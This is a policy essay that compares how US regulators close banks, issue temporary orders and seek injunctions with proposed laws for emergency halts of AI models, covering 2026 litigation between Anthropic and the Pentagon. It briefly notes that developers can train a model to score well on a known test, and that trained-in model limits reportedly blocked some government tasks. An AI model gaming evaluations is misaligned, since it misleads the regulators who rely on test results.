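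In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, decided on August 27, 2026, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied the *Mathews* balance and found a violation of due process. The government's entire written case was a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic could disable or alter its models during a military operation. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. The company could have cleared up the misunderstanding if anyone had asked. The judge accepted that real urgency can justify holding a hearing after the government acts, for example when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before a freeze. But the Pentagon tested each new model and controlled when to deploy it, so future versions created no urgency.

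A month later the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes a company, but lets the head of the agency delay both when "an urgent national security interest" requires immediate action. The company must then get its chance to respond as soon as practicable. The majority held that the Pentagon had met the constitutional standard by promptly telling Anthropic its reasons and then giving it a fair opportunity to contest them. Anthropic had objected that a further Pentagon decision in June could not make up for the missing process in March, according to MLex's *Anthropic says DOD 'decision' can't substitute for pre-decisional process* (2026).

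The different statutes explain part of the conflict, but the judges also saw the facts differently. The California judge thought the claim of danger failed once the government conceded the technical point. The D.C. Circuit majority found ample support for a different worry, that Claude might not work when the Pentagon needed it. Anthropic trains limits into Claude, those limits had sometimes blocked tasks for government users, and a dispute over an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether it could rely on the model. On motive, the California judge held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term. On either view, an official may not halt a model to punish its developer's opinions, even if the procedure is careful.

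The law may change again soon. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case on October 13, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive. The California case was still before a separate appeals court in October. For now, drafters of a halt law would be safer meeting the stricter standard, because a nationwide halt would harm a developer more than losing government work, and a civilian regulator could not rely on the military's freedom to choose its suppliers. The law should require the official to explain in writing, with evidence specific to the model, why the danger is too urgent to wait for the developer's reply.

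### How soon the hearing must follow

When officials act before a hearing, they must hold one afterwards while it can still help. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York's racing authorities suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses tested positive for a drug. The Supreme Court allowed them to suspend him without a full hearing because an expert's test gave them good grounds. But state law set no date for the later hearing and gave the board up to 30 days after it to decide. The Court held that this was unconstitutional because the trainer could have served the whole suspension before anyone ruled on it.

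The Court accepted a much longer wait in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988). The FDIC had suspended the president of an Iowa bank after a grand jury charged him with making false statements to the agency. He was entitled to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that, so he could wait up to 90 days. The justices considered how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed it and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. They gave weight to the grand jury's charge because an independent body had already found reason to believe he had committed a serious offence.

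These cases suggest that an official who orders an AI halt alone, on disputed test results, should have to justify it sooner than one whose evidence an independent body has already examined, though they don't establish a fixed number of days. The law must set deadlines for both the hearing and the decision, or a developer could be heard in the first week and still wait months for an answer.

Ordinary litigation can be too slow to meet this need. The Pentagon formally notified Anthropic of its designation on March 4, and on March 11 the company asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay, which would have suspended the designation during the case. The judges refused on April 8, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of interfering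 in military supply during a conflict. They sped up the case, but the final ruling still came 205 days after the notice. A court in California had blocked the measures with a preliminary injunction before it decided the whole case.

### Who pays for a mistaken halt

A developer that eventually wins its case may recover nothing for the time its model was offline. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, but owners of seized banks have usually failed to win payment on this ground. In *California Housing Securities v. United States* (1992), the owner of a savings association sued after regulators took it over. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears many claims for money against the government, held that the association had no right to keep the regulators out, because it had chosen to enter a heavily regulated business and to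 accept federal deposit insurance, which carried the possibility of seizure. In *Golden Pacific Bancorp v. United States* (1994), the same court rejected a similar claim over a New York bank that the Comptroller of the Currency had closed, holding that the bank's owners could not reasonably have expected to be free of such a closure.

An AI developer could argue that it has made no such bargain. It generally needs no federal charter to train a model and receives nothing like deposit insurance. A licensing law that made consent to emergency halts a condition of the licence would weaken this argument. Even without such a law, a temporary halt might not count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, and that courts must decide such claims on their circumstances. A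 developer whose model was actually dangerous would have an especially weak claim.

Suing the government for carelessness is no easier. Thomas Gaubert was the largest shareholder of a Texas savings association whose management federal regulators had helped to replace. The regulators then advised the new managers on daily business, and the association failed. Gaubert claimed $75 million for his shares and $25 million for property he had pledged to support the association. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for some wrongs by its employees, but excludes choices that involve discretion. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covered even day-to-day decisions if they involved policy judgements. It would almost certainly cover a decision that a model is dangerous enough to halt. The exclusion does not protect an official who disobeys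 a specific legal instruction, so officials would find it harder to ignore a mandatory step in a halt law, such as notifying the developer within a day, than a general duty to act fairly.

In 1908 the Supreme Court could reassure the poultry company that it would have a real chance to recover its loss if the inspectors were wrong. A developer today can usually ask a court to cancel an unlawful federal order but has no dependable way to recover lost income, which affects how much weight the old precedents carry. Early court review is therefore more important, since it may be the only remedy that reduces the loss. But a judge who has had two days to read technical evidence might release a dangerous model.

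A narrow review by a judge within days of the halt would reduce that risk. The judge could check whether the statute covers the danger, whether the official has produced evidence of it, and whether a smaller restriction would be enough, leaving the harder technical dispute for a fuller hearing. Congress could also compensate developers for mistaken halts. That would be fairer to them, but an official who feared a large bill might wait too long to stop a dangerous model.

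### Other legal systems

The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would harm them. The EU's Court of Justice nevertheless accepted in *Kadi* (2008) that authorities may initially freeze a suspect's assets without warning, because the suspect could otherwise move the money. The authorities must then promptly give their reasons. EU institutions can also owe damages for unlawful action, but generally only if the breach is sufficiently serious.

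In 2009, the UK Treasury barred the country's financial sector from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, because of alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. Although the bank had a statutory right to challenge the order in court afterwards, the Supreme Court held in 2013 that the Treasury should still have warned the bank and heard its answer first, since nothing had made that impractical. The court struck the order down.

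## Closing a bank

US officials can close a bank without a hearing, and a court can rarely restore it afterwards. The law allows this because a failing bank may keep losing other people's money. Once the owners have lost their own stake, they can gamble with insured deposits and keep any winnings, while the FDIC covers the losses. Officials also have reasons to delay a closure, so in 1991 Congress tied the decision to a number on the bank's balance sheet.

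### The steps of a closure

Regulators usually know a lot about a bank before it fails. Every bank reports its balance sheet each quarter, and examiners inspect it at least once every 12 to 18 months and may read any loan file. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the Treasury, charters and examines national banks. States charter the others and share their supervision with either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

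Examiners pay most attention to capital, which is roughly the amount by which a bank's assets exceed its debts. The 1991 rules, in the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action*, sort banks into five categories by capital and add restrictions at each step down. An undercapitalized bank must submit a plan to rebuild its capital, and it may not pay dividends or grow freely. Regulators can make a significantly undercapitalized bank sell shares, replace its managers or merge. A bank is critically undercapitalized when its tangible equity is 2% of total assets or less, according to the FDIC's *Prompt Corrective Action* (2024). Tangible equity is broadly the owners' stake, excluding items such as goodwill that could not be sold to pay depositors.

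Within 90 days of a bank falling below the 2% line, its federal regulator must appoint a receiver or conservator, or take another action that would cost the insurance fund less in the long run. The FDIC must agree to the alternative, and the regulator must document its reasons and reconsider them every 90 days. If the bank is still below the line about nine months after crossing it, the regulator must appoint a receiver unless the heads of both agencies certify that the bank is viable.

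An example shows how the trigger works. A bank has assets of $1,000 million and debts of $960 million, mostly deposits, so its tangible equity is $40 million. Several property developers then stop repaying their loans. The bank expects to lose $15 million on the loans, but the examiners expect it to lose $21 million.

| | Before the losses | Bank's estimate | Examiners' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
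| Assets | $1,000m | $985m | $979m |
| Debts | $960m | $960m | $960m |
| Tangible equity | $40m | $25m | $19m |
| Equity as a share of assets | 4.0% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Category | Adequately capitalized | Significantly undercapitalized | Critically undercapitalized |

Whether the clock starts depends on a disagreement over $6 million, well under 1% of the bank's assets. The ratio can also leave out a loss completely. Suppose that, before the developers stopped paying, $200 million of the bank's assets were bonds that would have sold for $170 million. If the bank intends to keep them until they mature, accounting rules let it value them at about what it paid. Its reported ratio would be 4.0%, but at market prices it would be 1.0%.

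The authority that chartered the bank normally decides when to close it, though federal regulators can step in if a state does not act. Regulators can close a bank before it reaches the 2% line if it cannot pay its depositors or is hiding its records, among other grounds. The FDIC then becomes receiver. The law requires this for national banks, and states nearly always choose the FDIC for the banks they charter.

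By then the FDIC has usually spent weeks confidentially inviting other banks to bid for the deposits. It generally has to accept the option that costs the insurance fund least. Officials typically arrive after closing time on a Friday, and the branches reopen by Monday under the buyer's name. Depositors can keep using their cards and cheques. Shareholders usually lose everything, and depositors may lose part of any balance above the insured limit of $250,000.

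### What a closed bank can win in court

In early 1991, OCC examiners reviewed the bad-loan reserves of two banks owned by James Madison Limited. On May 1, the OCC told the banks to add about $31.6 million to those reserves, which left them with a combined net worth of minus $15.8 million, as Judge Tatel recounts in *James Madison Limited v. Ludwig* (1996). The OCC gave the banks a chance to propose a recovery plan, rejected the plan and declared them insolvent. On Friday, May 10, the FDIC (1991) announced that Signet, another bank, would take over their deposits.

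The owner sued in 1993, and the D.C. Circuit ruled three years later. The judges asked only whether the examiners had given rational reasons in the written record, and did not estimate the banks' losses themselves. In one dispute, a borrower was two months late on an unsecured $4 million loan and had offered a farm as security. An appraiser had valued the farm at $11.9 million, assuming the county would allow houses on it. The examiners doubted the county would and required a reserve of $1.75 million, which the court found reasonable.

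The court also held that the banks had no right to a hearing before the OCC closed them or before the FDIC sold their assets. A delay could have increased the losses, and the banks had already had many chances to object during the examination. Their managers, auditors and consultants had met the examiners repeatedly, and the banks had submitted a written critique of the method. OCC staff from outside the examination had also checked the results. These exchanges gave the banks much of what a prior hearing would have provided, although no independent judge presided.

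The FDIC had argued that no court could remove it as receiver, citing a 1989 law that forbids courts to "restrain or affect" a receiver's use of its powers. Tatel read the law as protecting only a properly appointed receiver, so a court could still remove one that the OCC had appointed unlawfully. Earlier, in *American Bank, N.A. v. Clarke* (1991), a New Mexico bank learned of its closure in advance and persuaded a judge to block it. A different appeals court lifted the injunction and held that judges could not review the OCC's finding of insolvency. Congress has since given national banks 30 days to sue for a receiver's removal, the same deadline that state banks and savings associations already had.

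Winning such a suit might achieve little. James Madison asked for the unsold assets, the proceeds of the rest, the charters and the files. A judge could have ordered the FDIC to hand these over, but could not have ordered depositors to leave Signet or former staff to return. The D.C. Circuit later said it had not decided whether a judge could stop the FDIC from selling a bank's assets while a challenge was pending. According to a Justice Department brief, the Fourth Circuit refused in one case to undo a receiver's sale of a borrower's debt. The law review note *D.C. Circuit Lets the Sacred Cow Run Loose* (1996) argues that a strict reading of the 1989 law is the more reasonable one but treats injured plaintiffs badly, and that Congress should change the law. Compensation is also unlikely, as the owners of other seized banks found.

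Officials face a separate check when they may have acted too late. If a failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the inspector general of the bank's federal regulator must carry out a material loss review. The review, normally due within six months, has to explain why the bank's problems led to the loss and recommend how to prevent similar losses. An inspector general cannot recover the money or punish anyone, but must investigate even if no one sues. Courts seldom protect depositors and taxpayers against forbearance, and these reviews give them some protection.

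### The evidence that regulators wait too long

Congress wrote the 1991 rules after the savings and loan crisis. Savings and loan associations took short-term deposits and used them to make home loans at fixed rates for up to 30 years. When interest rates soared around 1980, the associations had to pay more for deposits than they earned on old loans, and many became insolvent at market prices. Closing the insolvent ones in 1983 would have cost roughly $25 billion, but their federal insurer had only about $6 billion. Regulators lowered the capital requirements and loosened the accounting rules, while Congress let the associations make riskier loans. More than 1,000 failed between 1986 and 1995. FDIC researchers later put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion. The delay in closing insolvent associations and a collapse in property prices in several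 states both contributed to the increase.

*Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy?* compares states where regulators showed more forbearance in those years with states where they showed less. To separate the effect of forbearance from local economic conditions, it uses differences in how widely a particular type of bank charter had spread in the 1800s. States with more forbearance had more lending and property activity at first, but deeper falls in property, credit and output after the forbearance ended in 1989. The study estimates that stricter policy could have avoided the national recession of 1990–1991, though that is a large conclusion to draw from differences between states.

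Politics can also affect when a government closes a bank. *The Politics of Bank Failures* (Brown and Dinç, 2005) followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging economies from 1994 to 2000. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or cancel its licence before an election than after one. *Too Many to Fail?*, a second study of the same banks by Brown and Dinç, found that governments also waited when other banks were weak. Of 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40. As the health of a country's other banks rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, a bank's risk of takeover or closure increased by about 15 to 40 percent. The banks that governments eventually took over or closed had been losing an average of 1.9% of their assets a year, which suggests that many had been unprofitable for some time. Forty cases is a small sample, but the pattern held after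 allowing for financial crises, economic conditions and the size of each bank.

Liu and Ngo (2013), in *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure*, report a similar election effect in the United States. Using differences in when states elect governors, they estimated that a bank was about 45% less likely to fail in the year before an election. The effect came entirely from states where the governor's party controlled both houses of the legislature. But the 45% figure depends on their statistical adjustments. Their raw count for all types of banks since 1934 shows 941 failures in the 12 months before these elections and 963 in the 12 months after.

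They also describe AmTrust, a savings institution in Cleveland that missed a deadline to raise capital at the end of 2008. The FDIC then tried to seize it, but a local congressman and the mayor persuaded the Treasury and the White House to stop the seizure, which delayed the closure by 11 months. AmTrust's common equity fell by $667 million over the year before it closed, and the failure cost the insurance fund $2 billion.

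*When time is not on our side* (Cole and White, 2017) gives the best estimate of what delay costs under the 1991 rules. It covers 433 commercial banks that regulators closed between 2007 and 2014. Cole and White reduced the value of each bank's bad loans by standard percentages and found the date when its capital, measured this way, fell below 2% of assets. On average, that date came 12 to 18 months before the actual closure (Hellegaard, 2017, *Closing Failing Banks Sooner Could Save Billions of Dollars*). Closing the banks then could have saved up to $18.5 billion, or 37% of the $49.8 billion that the FDIC expected the closures to cost. But this figure covers only banks that failed. The same rule, applied to every bank, might have closed some that would have recovered, and the estimated saving does not subtract the cost of those mistakes.

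Even without that estimate, the FDIC's losses suggest that banks' reported numbers lagged far behind their real losses. *Did the Financial Reforms of the Early 1990s Fail?* (Balla, Prescott and Walter, 2015) explains that the rules require regulators to close banks before their recorded capital turns negative. If the records had been accurate and regulators had closed each bank on time, the FDIC would have lost little, instead of nearly $50 billion.

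But closing banks as early as possible is not always best, because closures are themselves expensive. The economist Linda Schilling, in work described by the Becker Friedman Institute, looks for the best delay given the share of deposits that is insured. *Supervising Failing Banks* (Verner, 2026) notes that critics accuse supervisors both of acting too late and of restricting credit too much. Still, most of these studies suggest that supervisors tend to act too late, and the savings and loan crisis shows how costly delay can become.

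### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank never fell below the 2% line before the run that caused it to fail in March 2023. An essay in the Yale Journal on Regulation called it "a bond fund grafted onto a smaller loan book". By the end of 2022, rising interest rates had left it with about $15 billion of losses on bonds it planned to hold to maturity, against equity of about $16 billion. These losses did not count against its capital, so it was officially well capitalized.

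The bank set off the run on March 8, when it announced its plan to raise capital and a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of other bonds. California's regulator closed it two days later, without waiting until Friday evening, when banks are usually closed. A 90-day clock would have been too slow even if it had started. The FDIC had no buyer ready, so it moved the deposits to a temporary bank it created, which opened on Monday. It sold most of the business to First Citizens two weeks later.

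Supervisors had seen many of the problems. The Federal Reserve's own review, published seven weeks after the failure, counted 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. It called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", as quoted by the Senate Banking Committee. It also criticised the Federal Reserve's supervisors for being too slow to identify problems and act on them, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Supervisory staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks, gather more evidence before reaching conclusions and show due process. In August 2022 they had started work on an enforcement agreement to make the bank improve its management, but had not finished it when the bank failed.

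The Federal Reserve later described that review as rushed and limited in scope, and hired an outside firm to do another. The new review found that supervisors had known about the bank's main weaknesses at least nine months before it failed, according to EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* (2026). In a speech the Federal Reserve published in July 2026, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, argued that supervisors had lost their focus on serious financial risks, and that their work had been ineffective even though they issued dozens of findings.

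The second review has its own critics. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), a senator suggested that it might be a waste of money, since the government had already conducted at least three reviews. *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure* (Campbell, 2026) reports doubts about whether it would be politically neutral. Both reviews found that supervisors were slow, but they give conflicting explanations.

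Officials would have had weak grounds for closing the bank in 2022, because it was still paying everyone and its reported capital was well above the trigger. They could more easily have made it sell some bonds, protect itself against rising rates or attract more stable deposits. If a regulator's only strong power is to close a bank, it may hesitate until closure is unavoidable.

### How well this fits an AI halt

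The 2% line limits officials' freedom to favour a bank or put off a decision, but it works only because banks and regulators use the same definition of capital. AI has no agreed measure of danger. Computing power is fairly easy to count, but two models trained with the same amount can have very different abilities and safeguards. Tests measure these more directly, but the results change with the tools a model can use and the number of attempts it gets, and a developer can train a model to do well on a known test.

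Bank capital measures did not reveal the trouble at Silicon Valley Bank, even after generations of work on accounting rules. An AI law that halted every model above a fixed test score would probably stop some harmless models and miss dangers the test did not cover. A score would be more useful as a trigger for an investigation, after which an official would decide whether to halt the model based on the wider evidence.

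The rule that regulators must explain why they have not closed a bank would transfer better to AI. An AI regulator with strong evidence of danger could have a few days to either restrict the model or explain in writing why it had not, and would then have to reconsider at fixed intervals. In banking, the FDIC must approve any alternative to closure, and it has good reason to be strict because its fund pays if the delay goes wrong. No AI agency would suffer a similar loss after a late halt, so requiring a second agency's approval might add less pressure to act. An automatic review after serious harm, modelled on the material loss review, would help make up for this. The reviewer would need access to the regulator's records of the warnings it received and the halts it considered, including those it rejected.

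The James Madison case also gives an AI regulator a reason to start talking to developers early. The OCC could defend closing the banks without a prior hearing partly because it had spent months discussing the evidence with them. A regulator that had tested a model and gone through the results with its developer could make a similar argument. Skipping the hearing would be much harder to justify if the developer had never seen the evidence.

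The limits on courts are a poor model for AI. The buyers of a closed bank's loans and deposits need to know that a court won't undo the sale, much as sellers to the Treasury did in 2008. A halt involves no sale, and the developer can usually switch the model back on if a judge lifts the order, so the case for barring judges from suspending a halt during a legal challenge is weaker.

Customers could be worse off after an AI halt than after a bank closure. When a bank fails, the FDIC can move its deposits to a sound bank and leave the bad loans and managers behind. With a dangerous model, the useful service and the danger come from the same system, so another company could not safely take it over and run it unchanged. The developer might be able to offer an older model, but a hospital that used the halted model to sort urgent messages, for example, would need a replacement that staff had already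 tested. Unless the developer or the hospital had prepared one, the hospital could lose the service on the day of the order.

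## Cease-and-desist orders and court injunctions

A regulator can often stop a harmful practice without closing the firm. Bank regulators can issue a cease-and-desist order themselves, which the bank can then challenge. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US law against deceptive selling and unfair competition, can also issue such orders, but only at the end of a long internal case. When it needs to act quickly, it asks a federal judge for an injunction. The AI proposals of 2026 differ on whether officials must go to court first. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated would require this, while other bills would let officials issue the order themselves.

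### How a bank agency gives an order

Under 12 U.S.C. 1818(b), a banking agency can open a case if it believes that a bank, or a person connected with it such as a director, has broken the law or engaged in an "unsafe or unsound practice", or is about to do so. The agency serves a notice of charges that states the facts and schedules a hearing, normally for 30 to 60 days later. An administrative law judge, who works inside the executive branch, hears the evidence and recommends a decision, and the head of the agency then decides. A contested order takes effect 30 days after the agency serves it, according to the statute as reproduced by CustomsMobile. The bank can appeal to a federal court of appeals, but must obey the order in the meantime unless the agency or the court suspends it.

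A bank could fail before the main case ends, so the 1966 act that created the power also allowed temporary orders, now in subsection (c). To issue one, the agency must find that the practice is likely, before the case ends, to make the bank insolvent, use up a significant part of its assets or earnings, weaken its condition, or otherwise harm its depositors. "Weaken" covers much more than insolvency, so the agency does not have to wait until a bank is close to failing.

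The agency does not have to hold a hearing first. According to the act's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the temporary order takes effect on service and lasts until the agency drops the charges or a final order replaces it. The bank has ten days to ask a federal district court to set the order aside, limit it or suspend it. The statute otherwise bars courts from interfering, so a bank that misses the deadline has little chance of early relief.

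A temporary order has to be based on a notice of charges, so officials must commit to a full case on the day they issue the order. In May 1976 the Comptroller of the Currency served the notice and the order together on Groos National Bank in Texas, two days after the bank had sued to keep him from acting on an earlier agreement (vLex's *Groos Nat. Bank v. Comptroller of Currency*).

Agencies can also issue a temporary order when a bank's records are so incomplete that examiners cannot work out its financial condition. An AI law could include a similar ground. Without one, a developer that kept no logs of what its model did would be harder to halt than one that kept good logs.

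### A temporary order in court

In May 1990 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), then the regulator of savings institutions, closed Mississippi Savings Bank, where Tommy Parker had been a director and officer. On November 16 the OTS charged Parker and nine others over bad loans, improper dividends and other losses. It also served Parker with a temporary order, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit described in *Parker v. Ryan* (1992). The order required him to post more than $13 million as security, hand over financial statements, and spend nothing beyond ordinary household expenses under $5,000 unless he could show hardship. It was meant to preserve his money for a later judgment and did not halt any business, since the bank had already closed.

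Parker sued on the tenth day, which gave him more time before the order could be enforced. The court followed earlier rulings that a temporary order is "effective" at once, but that the government can't have it enforced during the first ten days, and that enforcement after that isn't automatic if the person has sued. On January 2, 1991, a district judge told Parker to comply while the case continued. On March 8 the judge refused to suspend the order and issued an injunction enforcing it, without hearing any witnesses.

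The appeals court approved. In its view, a judge reviewing a temporary order should check that the order has a basis in fact and in the statute, without repeating the agency's investigation. The agency has to submit a sworn statement of specific facts that makes a prima facie case, meaning the evidence would justify the order if nobody rebutted it. The OTS had produced 35 pages of charges and a 20-page order, and the supervisor responsible for examining the bank had sworn to the facts in them. Parker never denied those facts. If he had denied them under oath, the judge could have held a short hearing on the disputed points or left them for the agency's own hearing.

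This test is lenient toward the agency, and an AI developer might find it frustrating. Even if the developer swore that officials had misread a laboratory result, the judge could send the dispute back to the agency, with the model offline in the meantime. But Parker did gain from suing. He argued that he could not post $13 million, and the OTS settled for $100,000. The appeals court took such concessions as a reason to doubt his complaints about the review. Still, the agency had first demanded about 130 times what it later accepted, and nobody outside the agency had checked the figure before Parker received the order.

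### Why most banks sign

Cases like Parker's are unusual because most banks agree to a consent order, which takes effect on the date it specifies. A hearing is expensive and usually public, and the evidence may frighten depositors. The bank will also need the same agency's approval for its next merger or branch, and it will face the same examiners next year. By negotiating, it can often soften the terms and avoid admitting wrongdoing. The agency saves staff time and avoids the risk of losing.

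FTC settlements work similarly. A firm can settle without admitting liability but gives up its right to judicial review, according to an FTC overview (2025). The FTC then normally invites public comments for 30 days before making the order final.

Consent makes an agency's power faster and cheaper to use, but no independent party tests the evidence. A developer facing a temporary halt might accept restrictions that the official could not have defended in court, just to get its model back online. A written consent order is still better than the private phone call a regulator might otherwise make, because outsiders can read the terms. A comment period would also give the developer's customers a say, though in an emergency it would have to come after the halt.

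### How the FTC persuades a judge

The FTC's internal procedure resembles the banking one. The Commission issues a complaint, an administrative law judge holds a trial, and the losing side can appeal to the Commission and then to a federal court. An order generally becomes final 60 days after service. A fraudulent business could keep collecting money during this process, so in 1973 Congress added section 13(b), which lets the FTC ask a district judge to stop a practice that breaks, or is about to break, any law the agency enforces. The FTC said on a now-archived page that going directly to court can stop a fraud "before too many consumers are injured".

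The FTC can seek a temporary restraining order, which lasts days or weeks, or a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the case is decided. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win and whether the benefits of an order outweigh the harm to the firm and others. A private company seeking an injunction normally has to prove that it will suffer irreparable harm without one, but the FTC does not, according to The WBK Firm's *9th Circuit*. The FTC also posts no bond to cover the firm's losses if the order turns out to be mistaken. If the FTC wants an injunction only until its internal case is over, it must file its complaint in that case by a date the judge sets, at most 20 days away (Asset Search Blog's *15 USC 53* (2014)).

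If an AI regulator is meant to face an easier test for injunctions than the ordinary one, the statute should say so explicitly. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court made federal labour officials meet the ordinary test because their statute said only that judges could grant relief they considered "just and proper".

Judges sometimes refuse the FTC's requests. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Loewen et al* (2012), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington denied it a restraining order. In January 1985, another judge partly granted the FTC's request against Evans Products, suspending foreclosures and requiring 30 days' notice of large asset sales. Six weeks later he denied a preliminary injunction, according to vLex's *F.T.C. v. Evans Products Co*. He considered the company's advertisements mere puffing and thought the claims about its sales staff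 required extensive oral testimony rather than written statements.

### One injunction, day by day

On June 2, 2026, the FTC sued 15 companies and eight people behind a group of subscription apps for fitness, PDF editing, horoscopes and other services (Revera's *FTC Halts Eight-App Subscription Network*). It accused them of hiding recurring charges and making subscriptions hard to cancel. The Commission had voted 2-0 to authorise the case.

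Two days later a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed the *Ex Parte Temporary Restraining Order as Modified* (2026). "Ex parte" means that he had heard only the FTC. Section 13(b) provides for notice to the defendant, but the general federal court rules let a judge act without it if waiting would cause immediate and irreparable harm. The judge found good cause to believe that the defendants would otherwise destroy records or move their assets, leaving nothing for refunds. He kept the order under seal, and the FTC announced it on June 17.

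The order required the defendants to disclose their terms, get consent before charging anyone and make cancellation simple, but it did not ban the apps. It also froze the defendants' assets and stopped them from depositing customers' payments, which probably hurt them more than the other requirements. It would expire after 14 days unless the judge extended it.

Ten of the defendants filed a written response on June 14, and their lawyers attended a hearing on June 18. The judge extended the order for another two weeks. Those ten then agreed to a preliminary injunction, which he entered on June 30. The other 13 never appeared. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction as to Non-Stipulating Defendants* (2026), issued on July 2, applied to them. None of the 23 had contested the FTC's evidence through to a ruling.

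The dates can be set beside Parker's:

| | Parker, 1990–1991 | Subscription apps, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | OTS serves its temporary order | FTC files its complaint |
| First court order to comply | Day 47 | Day 2 |
| Defendant's first filing | Day 10 | Day 12 |
| Preliminary injunction | Day 112 | Days 28 and 30 |

The cases differ in urgency, since Parker's bank had already closed. Still, issuing an order before going to court does not always bring compliance sooner, because the regulator has to go to court anyway if the firm resists.

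### What each method costs

A judge can act very quickly. In Midpage's *Federal Trade Commission v. Panda*, the FTC filed its complaint and received a restraining order on the same day in June 2024, with a hearing two weeks later. Preparing the evidence usually takes much longer. The FTC arrived with sworn statements from consumers and investigators, and the OTS had 55 pages ready for Parker. An official who learned at midnight that a model was helping people attack hospitals would have neither. That official could write a short order within the hour, but persuading a judge would take longer, even with one on call. Most large developers would probably obey an agency's order immediately, so issuing one without first going to court would save hours that matter in a fast-moving attack.

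Courts can keep a case secret for a time, which weakens secrecy as a reason to avoid them. The FTC's targets had no warning, and the public heard nothing for 13 days. A judge could also read classified evidence about an AI model in private. Confidentiality matters more for banks because of the risk of a run. The law requires bank agencies to publish final orders but lets them withhold some other enforceable documents if publication would be against the public interest. Customers of a halted AI model would notice within minutes, so keeping the order itself secret would achieve little.

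Agencies have more technical knowledge than courts. A bank examiner can judge a loan file better than most judges can, and an AI regulator's staff should know far more about testing models. Courts deal with this partly by deciding less. In an opinion published by vLex, an appeals court explained that a judge asked for a preliminary injunction under the FTC's statute does not decide whether the firm broke antitrust law, which is the FTC's job. But the judge must still find that the FTC is likely to win, and *Evans* shows how disputed facts can defeat the agency's request. A judge can easily assess photographs of a misleading checkout page, but a claim that a model could help somebody make a weapon may depend on disputed experiments, and a cautious judge might refuse to act on it until too late. A court could appoint its own technical adviser, though finding one without ties to the industry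 might be difficult.

The strongest argument for going to court first is that it protects against abuse. An official who wants to punish a developer for criticising the government has to give a judge a lawful reason and evidence to support it. This protection is weaker when the judge hears only one side, but a temporary restraining order issued without notice soon expires unless the official returns to court to defend it. By contrast, a bank agency's temporary order can last as long as the main case unless a court sets it aside, and the firm has ten days to ask a court to do so.

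Requiring a judge's approval also makes forbearance more likely, because officials who expect to lose in court may never ask.

### How precise the trigger should be

An agency that can act without a judge needs clear grounds, but Congress never defined "unsafe or unsound practice". Many courts used a description that the regulator John Horne gave Congress in 1966, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a narrower definition. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register on September 1, 2026, and took effect on November 2. The Federal Reserve did not join them but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026).

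The rule has two conditions. The bank must have acted contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation. That conduct must also have materially harmed the bank's finances, or be likely, if it continues, to harm them materially or create a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The definition does not apply to individuals, so a case like Parker's would still follow the older standards. The agencies made this exception because one person's misconduct would rarely do material harm to a large bank.

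Much of the debate was about the word "likely". Some commenters on the proposal wanted it to mean a probability of at least 51%, and some wanted a time limit within which the harm had to be likely. The agencies rejected both, because nobody can measure the probability of future events so exactly and the right period depends on the facts. Harm must be more than possible but need not be more likely than not. The agencies also refused to set a figure for "material" harm.

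Critics objected that regulators who wait until harm is likely will often act too late, and that the test excludes unlikely disasters. The second objection is especially serious for AI. Suppose one model has a 5% chance of enabling an attack that would cause $100 billion of damage, and another has a 60% chance of enabling frauds worth $10 million. The expected loss is $5 billion from the first model and $6 million from the second, but a test of "likely" harm might allow officials to halt only the second. An AI law could instead require less certainty as the possible harm grows, but always require specific evidence that the model can do what officials fear.

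The agencies kept a lower threshold for a milder measure. Examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", a criticism that the bank must act on, if material harm "could reasonably be expected" under foreseeable conditions. The agencies believe this threshold would have let them challenge Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022. But the bank's supervisors had already issued many findings, so they also needed to follow up with something stronger. An AI regulator could similarly demand tests or records on moderate evidence and reserve halts for better evidence, provided that it could escalate if a developer failed to respond.

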